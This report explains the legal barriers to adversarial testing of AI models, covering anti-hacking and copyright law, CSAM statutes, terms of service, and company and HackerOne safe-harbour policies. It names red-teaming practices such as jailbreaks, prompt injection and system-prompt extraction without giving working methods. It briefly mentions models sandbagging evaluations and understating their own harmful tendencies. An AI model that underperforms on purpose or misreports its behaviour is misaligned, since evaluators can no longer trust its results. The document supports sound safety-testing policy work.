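# Safe Harbours and Authorised Access for Adversarial Testing of AI Models

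## Why can it be unlawful to test an AI model for dangerous abilities?

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means deliberately trying to make an AI model fail or behave harmfully, to find and fix its weaknesses. A tester might try to get a chatbot to help with a cyberattack, or an image generator to produce an illegal picture. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red teaming" to computer security, where a red team is a group that has permission to imitate an attacker. People who test AI models may lack permission, and this causes much of the legal trouble.

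A successful test can look the same in law as the misuse that the tester hopes to prevent. It may break a criminal statute, an anti-hacking law or the contract the tester accepted when opening an account. Some companies and governments have responded with safe harbours, which are rules or promises that protect people who meet stated conditions from punishment they might otherwise face. The usual condition is good faith, meaning the tester is trying to find and fix flaws and takes reasonable care to avoid harm.

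### Why testers cannot simply ask

Few of these problems would arise if models could report reliably on themselves, but *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that they predict their own behaviour poorly. The study measured how twelve models behaved across nine evaluations, including tests of lying under pressure, misusing tools and abandoning a correct answer when a user pushed back. It then asked each model to predict its own rates. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation at all. Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28, so the answers mostly reflected a general theory of how AI assistants behave. On harmful behaviours, models also gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for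 themselves than for a generic agent.

Those results concern what a model tends to do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) studied models' estimates of their own abilities and found an error in the other direction. They asked models from three families to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them, and every model overestimated. Most models were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail, but their estimates are nowhere near enough to settle whether a model has a dangerous capability, meaning something it can do that would cause serious harm if misused.

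A single plain request will not show whether a model has a dangerous ability either. Testers also use elicitation, which means drawing out abilities that a simple question leaves hidden, for instance by giving the model tools or several attempts. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A tester who skips this step may badly underestimate what a skilled criminal could get from the same model. A model may also sandbag, which means strategically underperforming during an evaluation. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists sandbagging among the behaviours the institute tests for.

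The institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, though for some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort with one model as with another released six months apart from it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, human experts and automated attacks can consistently extract harmful behaviour from frontier systems, but red teams sometimes miss things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions it has and how many attempts it makes. These are good reasons to have more than one team test a model, but the additional teams are often the ones with the least legal protection.

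### Four barriers

Generating some outputs is a crime regardless of who does it. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that US law forbids intentionally generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with AI, and testers are not exempt merely because they are testing. A tester who intentionally gets a model to generate CSAM therefore commits the offence as soon as the test succeeds.

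Other laws concern how the tester gains access. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers accessing a computer without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers bypassing technical measures that protect copyright works. Both allow civil lawsuits and, in some circumstances, criminal charges, but it is hard to say how far either applies to attacks on an AI model's safeguards.

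Testing can also breach the developer's terms of service, which every account holder accepts. These terms commonly prohibit the prompts that an adversarial tester needs to try, and the company can enforce them by closing the account or going to court. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven major developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside testing.

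The last barrier is the law on secret and export-controlled information. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon might produce information that US law restricts even though no government office wrote it, and checking the model's answer may require someone with a security clearance. Under export rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreign colleague in the same laboratory can count as an export.

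### What can lift a barrier, and whom it binds

A company can offer a private legal safe harbour by promising not to sue, but the promise binds only that company. Longpre and colleagues propose wording in which the company waives conflicting terms of service and treats good-faith research as "authorized" under the CFAA. They pair it with a technical safe harbour, a promise not to suspend or restrict the tester's account, because a researcher who is safe from a lawsuit can still lose access. Neither promise prevents prosecution. The model owner's consent may mean that a tester has not committed an offence that depends on unauthorised access, but it makes no difference to offences involving illegal images.

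In 2022 the US government told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* requires them to follow the policy and to consult a specialist section before bringing any charge under that Act. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or private companies, and the law firm WSGR, in *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022), warned its clients that civil liability was still possible. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, says that a Justice Department policy or an executive order on testing could disappear at any time (Mithani, 2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*).

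A statutory defence is a ground, written into law, on which a court must acquit a person who faces a charge. It is stronger than a policy set out in a memo, because it binds the courts of the place that enacted it and a new government cannot drop it by changing the memo. But the tester may still have to go through an investigation and perhaps a trial before using the defence, so it may not reassure a university's lawyers. It also applies only within the legal system that enacted it. Mithani notes that Arkansas has a carve-out for adversarial testing in its law on possessing CSAM, but that this gives no protection from stricter federal law.

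Authorisation is permission given in advance to a named person or body. It usually carries conditions and can be withdrawn. On its own, it binds the authority that granted it, but whether it also binds a court depends on the statute behind it. Britain combines authorisation with a legal defence under section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations that give a defence to people they have authorised to test technology for illegal images. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that Parliament settles the principle, while officials handle the names and the technical conditions, which may need to change quickly. Testers must follow the conditions, and the regulations may make a breach punishable with a fine.

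A licence, in the sense that matters for secrecy and export law, is a government agency's permission for a specified activity that the law prohibits without one. An export licence might cover certain technical data, a certain recipient and a certain use, and it binds the government only within those limits. It does nothing about a company's terms of service. (Developers also use the word "licence" for the terms on which they release a model for download. That kind is a contract and belongs with the third barrier.)

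### Who does the testing

Contract and access laws pose little obstacle to a developer's own staff, who have the owner's permission to test the system, but the criminal law on outputs still restricts them. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), developers could not carry out safety testing for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) because of criminal liability. In the United States, Kale and colleagues found that developers reported either testing with lawful stand-ins for the illegal content or avoiding the subject. Runway, which makes image and video models, describes testing "to the extent legally permissible" in *Our Approach to Child Safety*. Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* advises imitating how real offenders misuse systems while staying within the law, which is hard to do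 fully when testing for CSAM.

Hired contractors are in a similar legal position to staff. Their agreement with the developer gives them the consent that an outsider lacks, within its scope, but it cannot make them immune from criminal law. They bring outside expertise, but the developer chooses them, and Longpre and colleagues see a conflict of interest whenever an organisation chooses its own examiner.

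Government bodies have different powers, but being part of the state does not automatically make testing lawful. The British scheme allows ministers to authorise people within the Home Office or another department, which would make little sense if officials were already exempt. In the United States, Kale and colleagues list law enforcement as the only group that can lawfully generate CSAM to assess a model, and add that police may lack the money or technical skill to do it. Even the hotlines that lawfully hold such material for child protection cannot generate it.

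Independent evaluators, whom the developer neither employs nor controls, can face all four barriers at once. They are also best placed to contradict a company's account of its own product. As of 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Their evidence came from informal discussions among people already doing such research, so it cannot show how many others never started.

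### A university researcher and an image model

Suppose a computer scientist at an American university wants to know whether a commercial image generator can be made to produce CSAM despite the company's safeguards. The researcher has no ties to the company, opens an ordinary paid account and accepts the terms of service.

The contract barrier applies from the first prompt. To the company, the researcher's activity may look the same as an offender's, so it is likely to suspend the account. Bypassing the safeguards might also lead to a claim under the access or circumvention laws. If the test succeeds, the researcher has generated an illegal image and probably possesses it, and approval from a university ethics board is not a defence. Secrecy and export law is the only barrier unlikely to matter here, though it would become relevant if the researcher asked a text model about weapons design.

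The most a company can promise the researcher is not to sue or suspend the account. This removes the contract problem and the company's own claims over access. But the company cannot waive the criminal law that applies to the image, so the researcher could still commit a federal offence using the account.

The Justice Department's 2022 policy would add little protection, because it governs charges under the CFAA, and making and possessing CSAM are offences under other statutes. A private understanding with the department might cover one company, but Mithani reports Pfefferkorn's objection that such agreements do not scale. A lone academic seems unlikely to get one.

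If Congress enacted a defence for good-faith testers, its effect would depend heavily on the drafting. Pfefferkorn has suggested extending immunity only to a company's employees and contractors, to stop offenders from posing as safety workers. That is a sensible precaution, but it would leave outside researchers with no protection. A wider defence would cover them in court but would not oblige the company to keep their accounts open. An artist who investigated whether Midjourney's image model reproduced copyrighted work had an account repeatedly suspended without warning. Longpre and colleagues put the cost of such suspensions in the hundreds of dollars, with bans on credit cards and email addresses making it difficult to open a new account.

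A British researcher with a ministerial authorisation would be in much the same position once regulations provide a defence to support it. Tests within the authorisation's conditions would no longer carry a criminal risk, but the company could still refuse to allow them.

The researcher could avoid using the company's service by downloading a model and running it on a university computer. The researcher would then have no account to lose, which is partly why so much independent testing had concentrated on Meta's downloadable Llama models by 2024. The terms of the download still apply, and generating an illegal image on that computer is the same crime as generating it through a company's website.

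## What can AI companies promise to outside testers?

An AI company can promise outside testers that it will not sue them or close their accounts. The main argument for both promises comes from the March 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues, a group of 23 people whose expertise includes AI safety, security, privacy and law. About 350 people signed an open letter in support.

The group adapted the idea from an earlier campaign about social media platforms, which had used their terms of service to keep researchers and journalists away from public posts. The group argued that AI companies have even more control over who studies them. Most leading models require an account, and the public cannot see what a model writes for each user.

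### The evidence for a problem

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours, but these were for conventional security flaws, such as a bug that lets an intruder into someone else's account. Cohere had none, although its usage policy allowed "intentional stress testing" if testers immediately reported any output that broke the rules. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had a process for appealing against enforcement, and none of the seven told users exactly why a prompt had broken the rules.

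The group also said that uncertainty leads many researchers to wait for someone else to go first and then follow that example. Some may choose milder tests, such as working with text when images would be more provocative, or share their findings only with close contacts. There was a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, lead author Shayne Longpre added that researchers may worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test.

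It is hard to tell how common suspensions are, because the group gave no total and withheld details of most of them to protect researchers' anonymity. It named Midjourney as the company that suspended accounts most often and said OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Its examples of legal pressure from AI companies come from copyright disputes. Midjourney's terms warned users whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You", and OpenAI responded to a New York Times lawsuit partly by alleging that the newspaper had hacked its model. Even if suspensions are rare, a researcher whose other projects depend on the same account has good reason to be careful.

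OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to "academic model safety research". The group thought this came closest to a full legal safe harbour, although it was still unclear which activities OpenAI meant to protect.

### What each side would promise

Under the legal safe harbour, the company waives its terms of service and treats the research as authorised. It also promises not to threaten or bring legal action against anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy, and it gives up claims against them for bypassing its technical protections. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will take steps to make it known that the work was done in good faith.

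In return, researchers must report flaws promptly and test only the systems the company has opened to testing. They must keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would be illegal. They must not disrupt the service, destroy data or invade anyone's privacy. If a flaw exposes other people's data, they must stop, report it and delete any copies.

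These conditions concern only what researchers do, so an artist with no institution would qualify on the same terms as a professor. The company does not need to approve anyone in advance, because it can review researchers' conduct afterwards, and anyone who broke the rules would lose the protection.

It therefore matters who decides whether a researcher broke the rules. In 2024, both Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered removing that clause the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. If a company alone judges good faith, it can withdraw its promise when the findings embarrass it. Under Longpre and colleagues' proposal, researchers would ultimately have to be able to justify their actions in court, but most hope to avoid a court case.

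The technical safe harbour is a looser commitment. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts that researchers use in good faith, and it could not restrict research just because the results might harm its interests. It would offer an access programme with independent review, hear appeals and reinstate researchers it had wrongly suspended.

The commitment on accounts is looser than the one on lawsuits because decisions about accounts are harder. A company can wait until it knows the facts before deciding whether to sue, but it has to decide what to do about a suspicious account while the prompts are still coming in, when a careful researcher and a criminal may be typing much the same thing.

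### Choosing whose accounts to protect

One way to tell them apart is to let another organisation vouch for the researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let universities, government bodies or civil society groups decide who gets access, an arrangement known as delegated permission. Each partner organisation would get its own keys to the company's API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. It could approve its own researchers and would be responsible for any misuse traced to its keys.

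Meta set a precedent by giving outside researchers access to social media data through an intermediary, the University of Michigan. For AI models, the group proposed a pilot through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that already shares resources between AI developers and nonprofits.

Delegation would spread the work of checking applicants and make it harder for a company to favour friendly researchers. But the company would still control access overall, and the group acknowledges that the scheme could fail if companies picked only a few partners or left out their critics. A university that has to answer for misuse might also hesitate to approve the riskiest tests, which may matter most.

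The alternative is for the company to keep the decision and allow appeals. Researchers would register their project beforehand, giving their affiliation, their API key, a timeline and the prohibited topics they planned to test. If the company's monitoring flagged an account, staff would look for a matching registration. Without one, they could suspend the account straight away. With one, they would check three things:

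- whether the researcher belonged to a recognised institution;
- whether the violations fitted the registered topics and dates;
- whether there was any sign that the researcher had broken the disclosure rules.

The company could still suspend an account that passed these checks, but it would have to tell the institution why. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who would decide in about 30 days. The company could also ask the head of the researcher's department to confirm that the institution supports the work.

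Longpre and colleagues expect this to rule out the vast majority of malicious users, which seems plausible, since few of them could get an institution to vouch for them. It would also rule out some of the people the proposal was meant to help. The legal safe harbour would have covered the work of the artist who lost several Midjourney accounts, but the technical one might not have, because the artist had no obvious institution to name. A nonprofit could fill this gap by sponsoring independent researchers, if the company accepted it as a partner.

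### HackerOne's standard wording

Each company that wants to make such a promise has to draft its own, and testers have to work out what each version means. HackerOne, which runs programmes for organisations that invite outsiders to report flaws, often for a reward (a bug bounty), offers a standard text instead. HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026. Its Gold Standard Safe Harbor, introduced in 2022, covers research on conventional software.

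HackerOne's legal chief, Ilona Cohen, told the news site CyberScoop that the company wanted a separate text for AI because the Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research, though it had reassured researchers, "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

An organisation that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* treats good-faith AI research on its own systems as authorised. It promises not to sue or report the researcher, including for bypassing technical protections, and grants a limited exemption from its terms of service. If a third party sues, the organisation will confirm on request that the research was in good faith, as far as it has the information. Most of this follows the legal half of the 2024 proposal.

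The definition of good faith is broad enough to include safety research. It covers testing for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so getting a chatbot to give dangerous advice could count even if nobody broke into anything. Researchers must try to avoid harming anyone and must use what they learn mainly to make the system or its users safer. Withholding findings until the company pays, or copying a model to build a competing product, may fall outside the definition.

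The text contains no promise about accounts. A company that adopts it could agree that a test was legitimate and still suspend the person who ran it. The exemption from the terms of service might make a suspension harder to justify, but that is much weaker than a promise to keep the account open or hear an appeal.

HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, its guidance for customers, is close to the 2024 proposal on who judges good faith. Under this guidance, a company should not decide alone, and if the two sides disagree, they should look to accepted practice in the field. The company also should not withdraw protection retroactively. These principles are sensible, but they appear only in the guidance. The statement that a company adopts has no procedure for settling a disagreement.

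HackerOne switches on the Gold Standard by default for new programmes, but customers must choose to adopt the AI version. Once they do, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off, which at least prevents a company from quietly dropping it during a dispute.

HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement. It listed Anthropic among its customers, but the AI safe harbour field is blank in the May 2026 record of Anthropic's bug bounty. Uptake of the older Gold Standard suggests that progress could be slow. In May 2026, about four years after that standard's launch, pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found that 171 of the 590 programmes visible to a researcher's account (29%) had adopted it.

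### What five developers offer

Anthropic has a legal safe harbour, but its main version does not cover attacks on its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, applies to technical flaws in websites and other systems and excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". The company still asks people to email it about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Someone who reports one has no clear assurance that the safe harbour covers the testing that found it. Anthropic's bug bounty rules of May 2026 make the same distinction, and both documents leave it to the company's "sole determination" whether a tester acted in good faith.

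Researchers who want permission to look for jailbreaks can apply to a separate scheme, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. It focuses on biological threats and pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of questions. Accepted applicants get free access to a version of the model for "authorized red-teaming activities". They must first sign a non-disclosure agreement, under which they need Anthropic's consent to publish any jailbreak they find, even after the company has fixed it. The scheme may suit researchers who want to help fix the model and earn a reward, but it is a poor fit for those who want to inform the public.

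OpenAI's wording has been more generous. Under its July 2024 bug bounty rules, OpenAI refused to pay for jailbreaks but extended its safe harbour to "model issues research" that followed the policy. Researchers had to report these issues through a separate form. Research could therefore qualify for legal protection even if it did not qualify for a reward.

OpenAI has since begun paying for some safety findings through a public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The programme covers, among other things, hidden instructions that hijack a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks remain outside the public programme, but OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as its biology bounty, which requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement. In its March announcement, OpenAI describes which findings qualify for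 a reward but does not promise to protect testers from lawsuits or account suspension.

Google welcomes reports of jailbreaks but does not pay for them. The dedicated AI reward programme it launched in October 2025 left out jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. This leaves open whether Google would take action against someone who tested for them. Longpre and colleagues found no safe harbour at Google in 2024.

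They did find one at Meta. It appeared to cover privacy and security problems with the Llama 2 model, such as attacks that extract training data, and Meta alone decided who qualified. Meta may have changed its policy since.

xAI provides the least reassurance. In a security notice from February 2026, xAI directs reports of jailbreaks to a safety email address and security flaws to its bug bounty. It tells participants in the bounty that they take part at their own risk and limits any damages it might owe them to $200. The notice contains no promise not to sue.

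| Company and date of policies | Legal promise for security research | Legal promise for testing model safety | Protection for accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025–2026 | Yes, at its sole discretion | Excluded from the main policy; separate permission by application | Exemptions for approved collaborators of staff |
| OpenAI, 2024–2026 | Yes | Yes, in the 2024 bounty rules | None in the 2026 safety bounty announcement |
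| Google, 2024–2025 | None found in 2024 | None found in 2024 | No appeals process found in 2024 |
| Meta, 2024 | Yes, at its sole discretion | Only for privacy and security flaws in the model | No appeals process found in 2024 |
| xAI, 2026 | None in its security notice | None in its security notice | None in its security notice |

Among these policies, Anthropic's exemption for collaborators comes closest to a technical safe harbour. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption, and if the company approves, it labels their account accordingly. Anthropic can therefore mark an account as belonging to a legitimate tester, but access depends on knowing someone inside the company, which is the favouritism that delegation should prevent. The exemption does not extend to the ordinary grant programme for safety researchers, whose successful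 applicants usually receive $1,000 in API credits. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* states that these researchers must still follow the Usage Policy and that the company will take action if too many of their prompts break it.

OpenAI also selects testers. CyberScoop describes a network of outside red teamers whom the company vets and commissions for particular projects, some of them for as little as five to ten hours a year. They may do valuable work with the company's full permission, but OpenAI can direct what they study.

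### Where the promises run out

A company can waive only its own legal claims, so Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments deal with tests for illegal content, by statute if necessary. A company may also have legal duties that conflict with a promise of confidentiality. Anthropic makes its safe harbour subject to its own "applicable laws and legal obligations". According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company sent 15,079 child-safety reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for such cases, in the first half of 2026. A promise not to sue may not keep a researcher's test out of those reports.

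The company also has no control over other people's rights. Suppose a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on a model rented from an AI developer. The bank can adopt HackerOne's text and authorise tests of the systems it controls, but HackerOne says an adopter cannot authorise research on somebody else's AI system. The developer could still close the bank's account or object to what the tester did to its model. If a tester shows that an image generator reproduces scenes from films, the company that owns the generator cannot waive the film studios' copyright. The company's offer to confirm the tester's good faith may be useful evidence if the studios sue, but it would not end the case.

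A company can also change its terms. Anthropic reserves the right to amend its bug bounty policy at any time, although flaws a researcher has already disclosed stay under the policy in force when they were disclosed. Someone halfway through a project may therefore have to report it under new rules. The HackerOne text also leaves a gap for unfinished work, because it covers research that reaches the company while its programme is active.

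Anthropic's arrangements changed in 2026. HackerOne had listed Anthropic's earlier disclosure programme as protected by the Gold Standard. That programme no longer accepts reports and directs researchers to the bug bounty. In the bounty's May 2026 record, the Gold Standard field is blank. Researchers in the bounty rely on Anthropic's own wording, including a clause that lets the company judge whether they acted in good faith.

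### Why companies hold back

In its 2024 rules, OpenAI explained that it keeps most safety problems out of its ordinary bug bounty because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address. Google also does not think a reward programme is the right place for them. These are good reasons not to pay a fixed price for every jailbreak, but weaker reasons to withhold a promise not to sue. Such a promise places little burden on the company and does not depend on how easily it can fix the problem.

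The case for caution over accounts is stronger. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month for its researcher programme and says it could not sustain a free programme of that size if it exempted participants from its Usage Policy. It reports that in the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures cover every kind of user and violation, so they do not show how often researchers lose access, but their scale explains why a company would hesitate to have staff study the motives behind each flagged account. Mistakes also happen often enough for an appeal to be worth having. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues had found no appeals process at Anthropic.

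Companies also want time to fix a flaw before the public hears about it. Researchers generally accept this, and the 2024 proposal includes coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. Companies and researchers disagree about how long researchers should have to wait. Longpre and colleagues suggest a period agreed in advance, usually 90 days, and OpenAI's 2024 rules said it aimed to authorise publication within that time. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, and its bug bounty policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. Without a deadline, a company could delay an unwelcome finding indefinitely without refusing permission.

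The hardest objection is that offenders would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that strict terms mostly discourage people who intend to obey them, so malicious users keep exploring weaknesses that honest researchers leave alone. They add that a promise conditional on good conduct would not protect offenders, because they will not meet the conditions. That is convincing for lawsuits, where the company can examine what happened before deciding whether to sue, but less so for accounts, because an offender who got through registration could extract harmful material before anyone reviewed the case. They believe the benefits of wider testing would outweigh the risk of misuse, but acknowledge that others may disagree and call for more empirical work on the trade-off.

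## Do anti-hacking and copyright laws permit good-faith testing?

If a company has made no promise to outside testers, they have to rely on the general law. In the United States, that law probably allows someone with a valid account to type hostile prompts into a chatbot. This is uncertain because it depends on how judges and officials have interpreted an anti-hacking statute from 1986 and a copyright statute from 1998, neither of which contains a defence for people who test AI models.

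### Access "without authorization"

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it an offence to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Congress did not define "without authorization", but courts generally apply it to outsiders who have no permission to enter. Exceeding authorized access means using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". A tester with an ordinary account is more likely to be charged with exceeding authorized access, so liability depends largely on whether the terms of service determine what an account holder is entitled to obtain.

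The Supreme Court rejected the broadest reading of those words in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had accepted money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the record was in a part of the system he was allowed to use, whatever his purpose. Justice Amy Coney Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either may or may not enter a computer, or a particular area of it such as a folder or database. She pointed out that, on the government's reading, an employee who read the news on a work computer could be committing a federal crime.

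In a footnote, the Court left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can make access unauthorised, or whether a contract can too. A contract term that puts part of a system off limits might therefore still make access to that part unauthorised. Restrictions on what customers do with a service they may enter are much weaker grounds for a charge than they were before 2021.

A trial judge in Washington, D.C., had already taken a similar view in a case closely resembling AI testing. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fictitious accounts on recruitment websites to see whether the sites discriminated by race or sex. Judge John Bates concluded that breaking the websites' terms in this way would not violate the CFAA, and dismissed the case as moot. His opinion helps researchers, but it does not bind other courts.

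These cases are easier to apply to some tests than to others. A customer who gets a chatbot to give dangerous advice has received an answer the company did not want to give, but has not obviously entered a closed part of its computers. If the prompt instead brings back another customer's conversation, the tester has obtained information that was off limits, and using a prompt rather than a stolen password hardly changes that. Extracting the hidden instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before the user's first message falls somewhere between the two. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer has little to fear from the CFAA, because they decide who may access that computer.

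Researchers face the most legal risk after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking terms of service was not enough for liability. But Power Ventures had kept collecting data after Facebook told it in writing to stop and blocked its IP addresses, and the court held that this was access without authorisation. A researcher who opens a second account after a suspension could be in a similar position, especially if the company has told them in writing to stay off the service.

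The CFAA also prohibits intentionally damaging a computer, which includes making a service unavailable, so a test that floods a company's servers could be an offence even if the tester was authorised to log in. To sue, a company usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating an incident can count towards that figure, so a few days of engineers' time might be enough.

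### The 2022 charging policy

The Justice Department's 2022 policy against prosecuting good-faith security research defines that research fairly narrowly, as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". Researchers must also try to avoid harm, use their findings mainly for safety and not demand money to keep quiet, which are much like the conditions in HackerOne's text.

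This definition clearly covers a test of whether a chatbot leaks customers' data, but not a test of whether it gives worse career advice to women, because nothing about the system's security has failed. It is less clear whether the definition covers tests for dangerous capabilities. The policy mentions safety as well as security, but only in describing how researchers should use their findings. They must still have been looking for a security flaw, and a model that can explain how to make a poison may not have one, since it may be working as its developers built it.

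Bias researchers get some protection from a different part of the policy. The department does not consider a federal charge justified merely because someone has broken an access restriction in a website's terms of service or created fictional accounts on hiring or housing websites. This covers much of what the academics in *Sandvig* wanted to do. The protection weakens once a company has clearly told a researcher to stay away, because the department then treats further access as unauthorised. Unlike a security researcher, a bias researcher who carried on could not invoke the good-faith rule.

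In late 2024, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which runs the Hacking Policy Council, a lobbying group, reported that the department was exploring protections under the CFAA for people who disclose flaws in AI. HackerOne's legal chief still considered the position uncertain in January 2026, which suggests that researchers still lacked the assurance they wanted.

### How section 1201 works

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally bans people from circumventing the digital locks that restrict who can get at copyrighted works, according to the Library of Congress's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024). Circumventing includes decrypting a work, or otherwise bypassing or disabling its protection, without the copyright owner's authority. Congress passed the law in 1998 to strengthen copyright owners' protection in the digital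 market. Because copyright also covers software, the rule applies to the programs inside phones, cars and medical devices.

Section 1201 could also apply to AI models if a company encrypts or otherwise locks them, though it protects only copyrighted works. The code that runs a model probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether copyright covers the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, since no person wrote them.

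A copyright owner can sue for $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention without proving any financial loss. Criminal charges require a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so an unpaid academic is unlikely to face them. The risk may be slightly higher for a tester who hopes to collect a bug bounty.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act has its own exemption for security testing, but it is of little use to an independent evaluator. The owner or operator of the computer must authorise the testing, and the testing must not break any other law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A contractor hired by the developer can meet these conditions, but an outsider whom the developer has refused cannot.

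Congress also lets the Librarian of Congress grant temporary exemptions from the ban every three years for particular uses of particular kinds of work. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, first takes evidence and makes a recommendation. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses of those works over the next three years. The Register also considers the effect on research and on the market for the works.

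Supporters must also prove that the ban on breaking digital locks causes the difficulty. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) shows how strictly the Register applies this test. Academics who analyse large collections of films and books by computer wanted to share those collections with other universities. One of them had spent only $6,500 of a $100,000 grant on buying DVDs and breaking their locks, and most of the rest on the people who built the collection. The Register concluded that the main obstacle was the cost of preparing the material rather than the ban. The academics got part of what they wanted only because the wording of their existing exemption was also holding them back.

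One temporary exemption already covers good-faith security research on software, provided the software is on a device the researcher has lawfully acquired or on a computer whose owner or operator has given permission. This suits someone who buys an internet-connected doorbell and takes its software apart at home, and it could also cover a model stored on a phone. It does not help much with a model that runs on the developer's servers, because the researcher has not acquired those servers and may not have permission to test them.

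### The 2024 request

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for a new exemption that would let researchers bypass the locks on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". Supporters including the Hacking Policy Council, HackerOne, OpenPolicy, Cranium AI, and academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford soon asked for the exemption to cover "AI trustworthiness research". This meant tests for discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs as well as bias. Weiss agreed and added sexual imagery to the list.

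They argued mainly that the existing exemption covered only security. A researcher might use the same methods to look for a leak of private data and for racial bias, but could claim protection only for the first. Their evidence dealt largely with research that companies had not authorised and the obstacles to it: built-in safeguards, limits on how quickly an account can send requests, and bans. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner both wrote in strong support of AI research that went beyond security.

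The opponents were mostly organisations that depend on digital locks. They included the bodies that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption, trade associations for films, music, video games and news, and an association of app developers. They argued that supporters had not shown that section 1201 was stopping anyone's research or made clear which locks they needed to break. They also thought the exemption might be unsafe.

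The objection about locks put the supporters in an awkward position. To win an exemption, they had to show that section 1201 hindered their testing, which meant arguing that their own methods might be illegal. The Hacking Policy Council therefore also asked the Copyright Office to confirm, if it could, that common testing techniques did not violate section 1201 even without an exemption.

The Register must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications policy. NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (September 2024) backed the researchers, with a reservation. The agency thought that section 1201 did not cover several of the supposed locks and several of the methods for getting past them. If the Register agreed, NTIA wanted her to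 say so explicitly, because the uncertainty itself burdened important research. If she found that section 1201 applied, it wanted her to grant the exemption. As a fallback, it suggested interpreting the security exemption to include at least some trustworthiness research.

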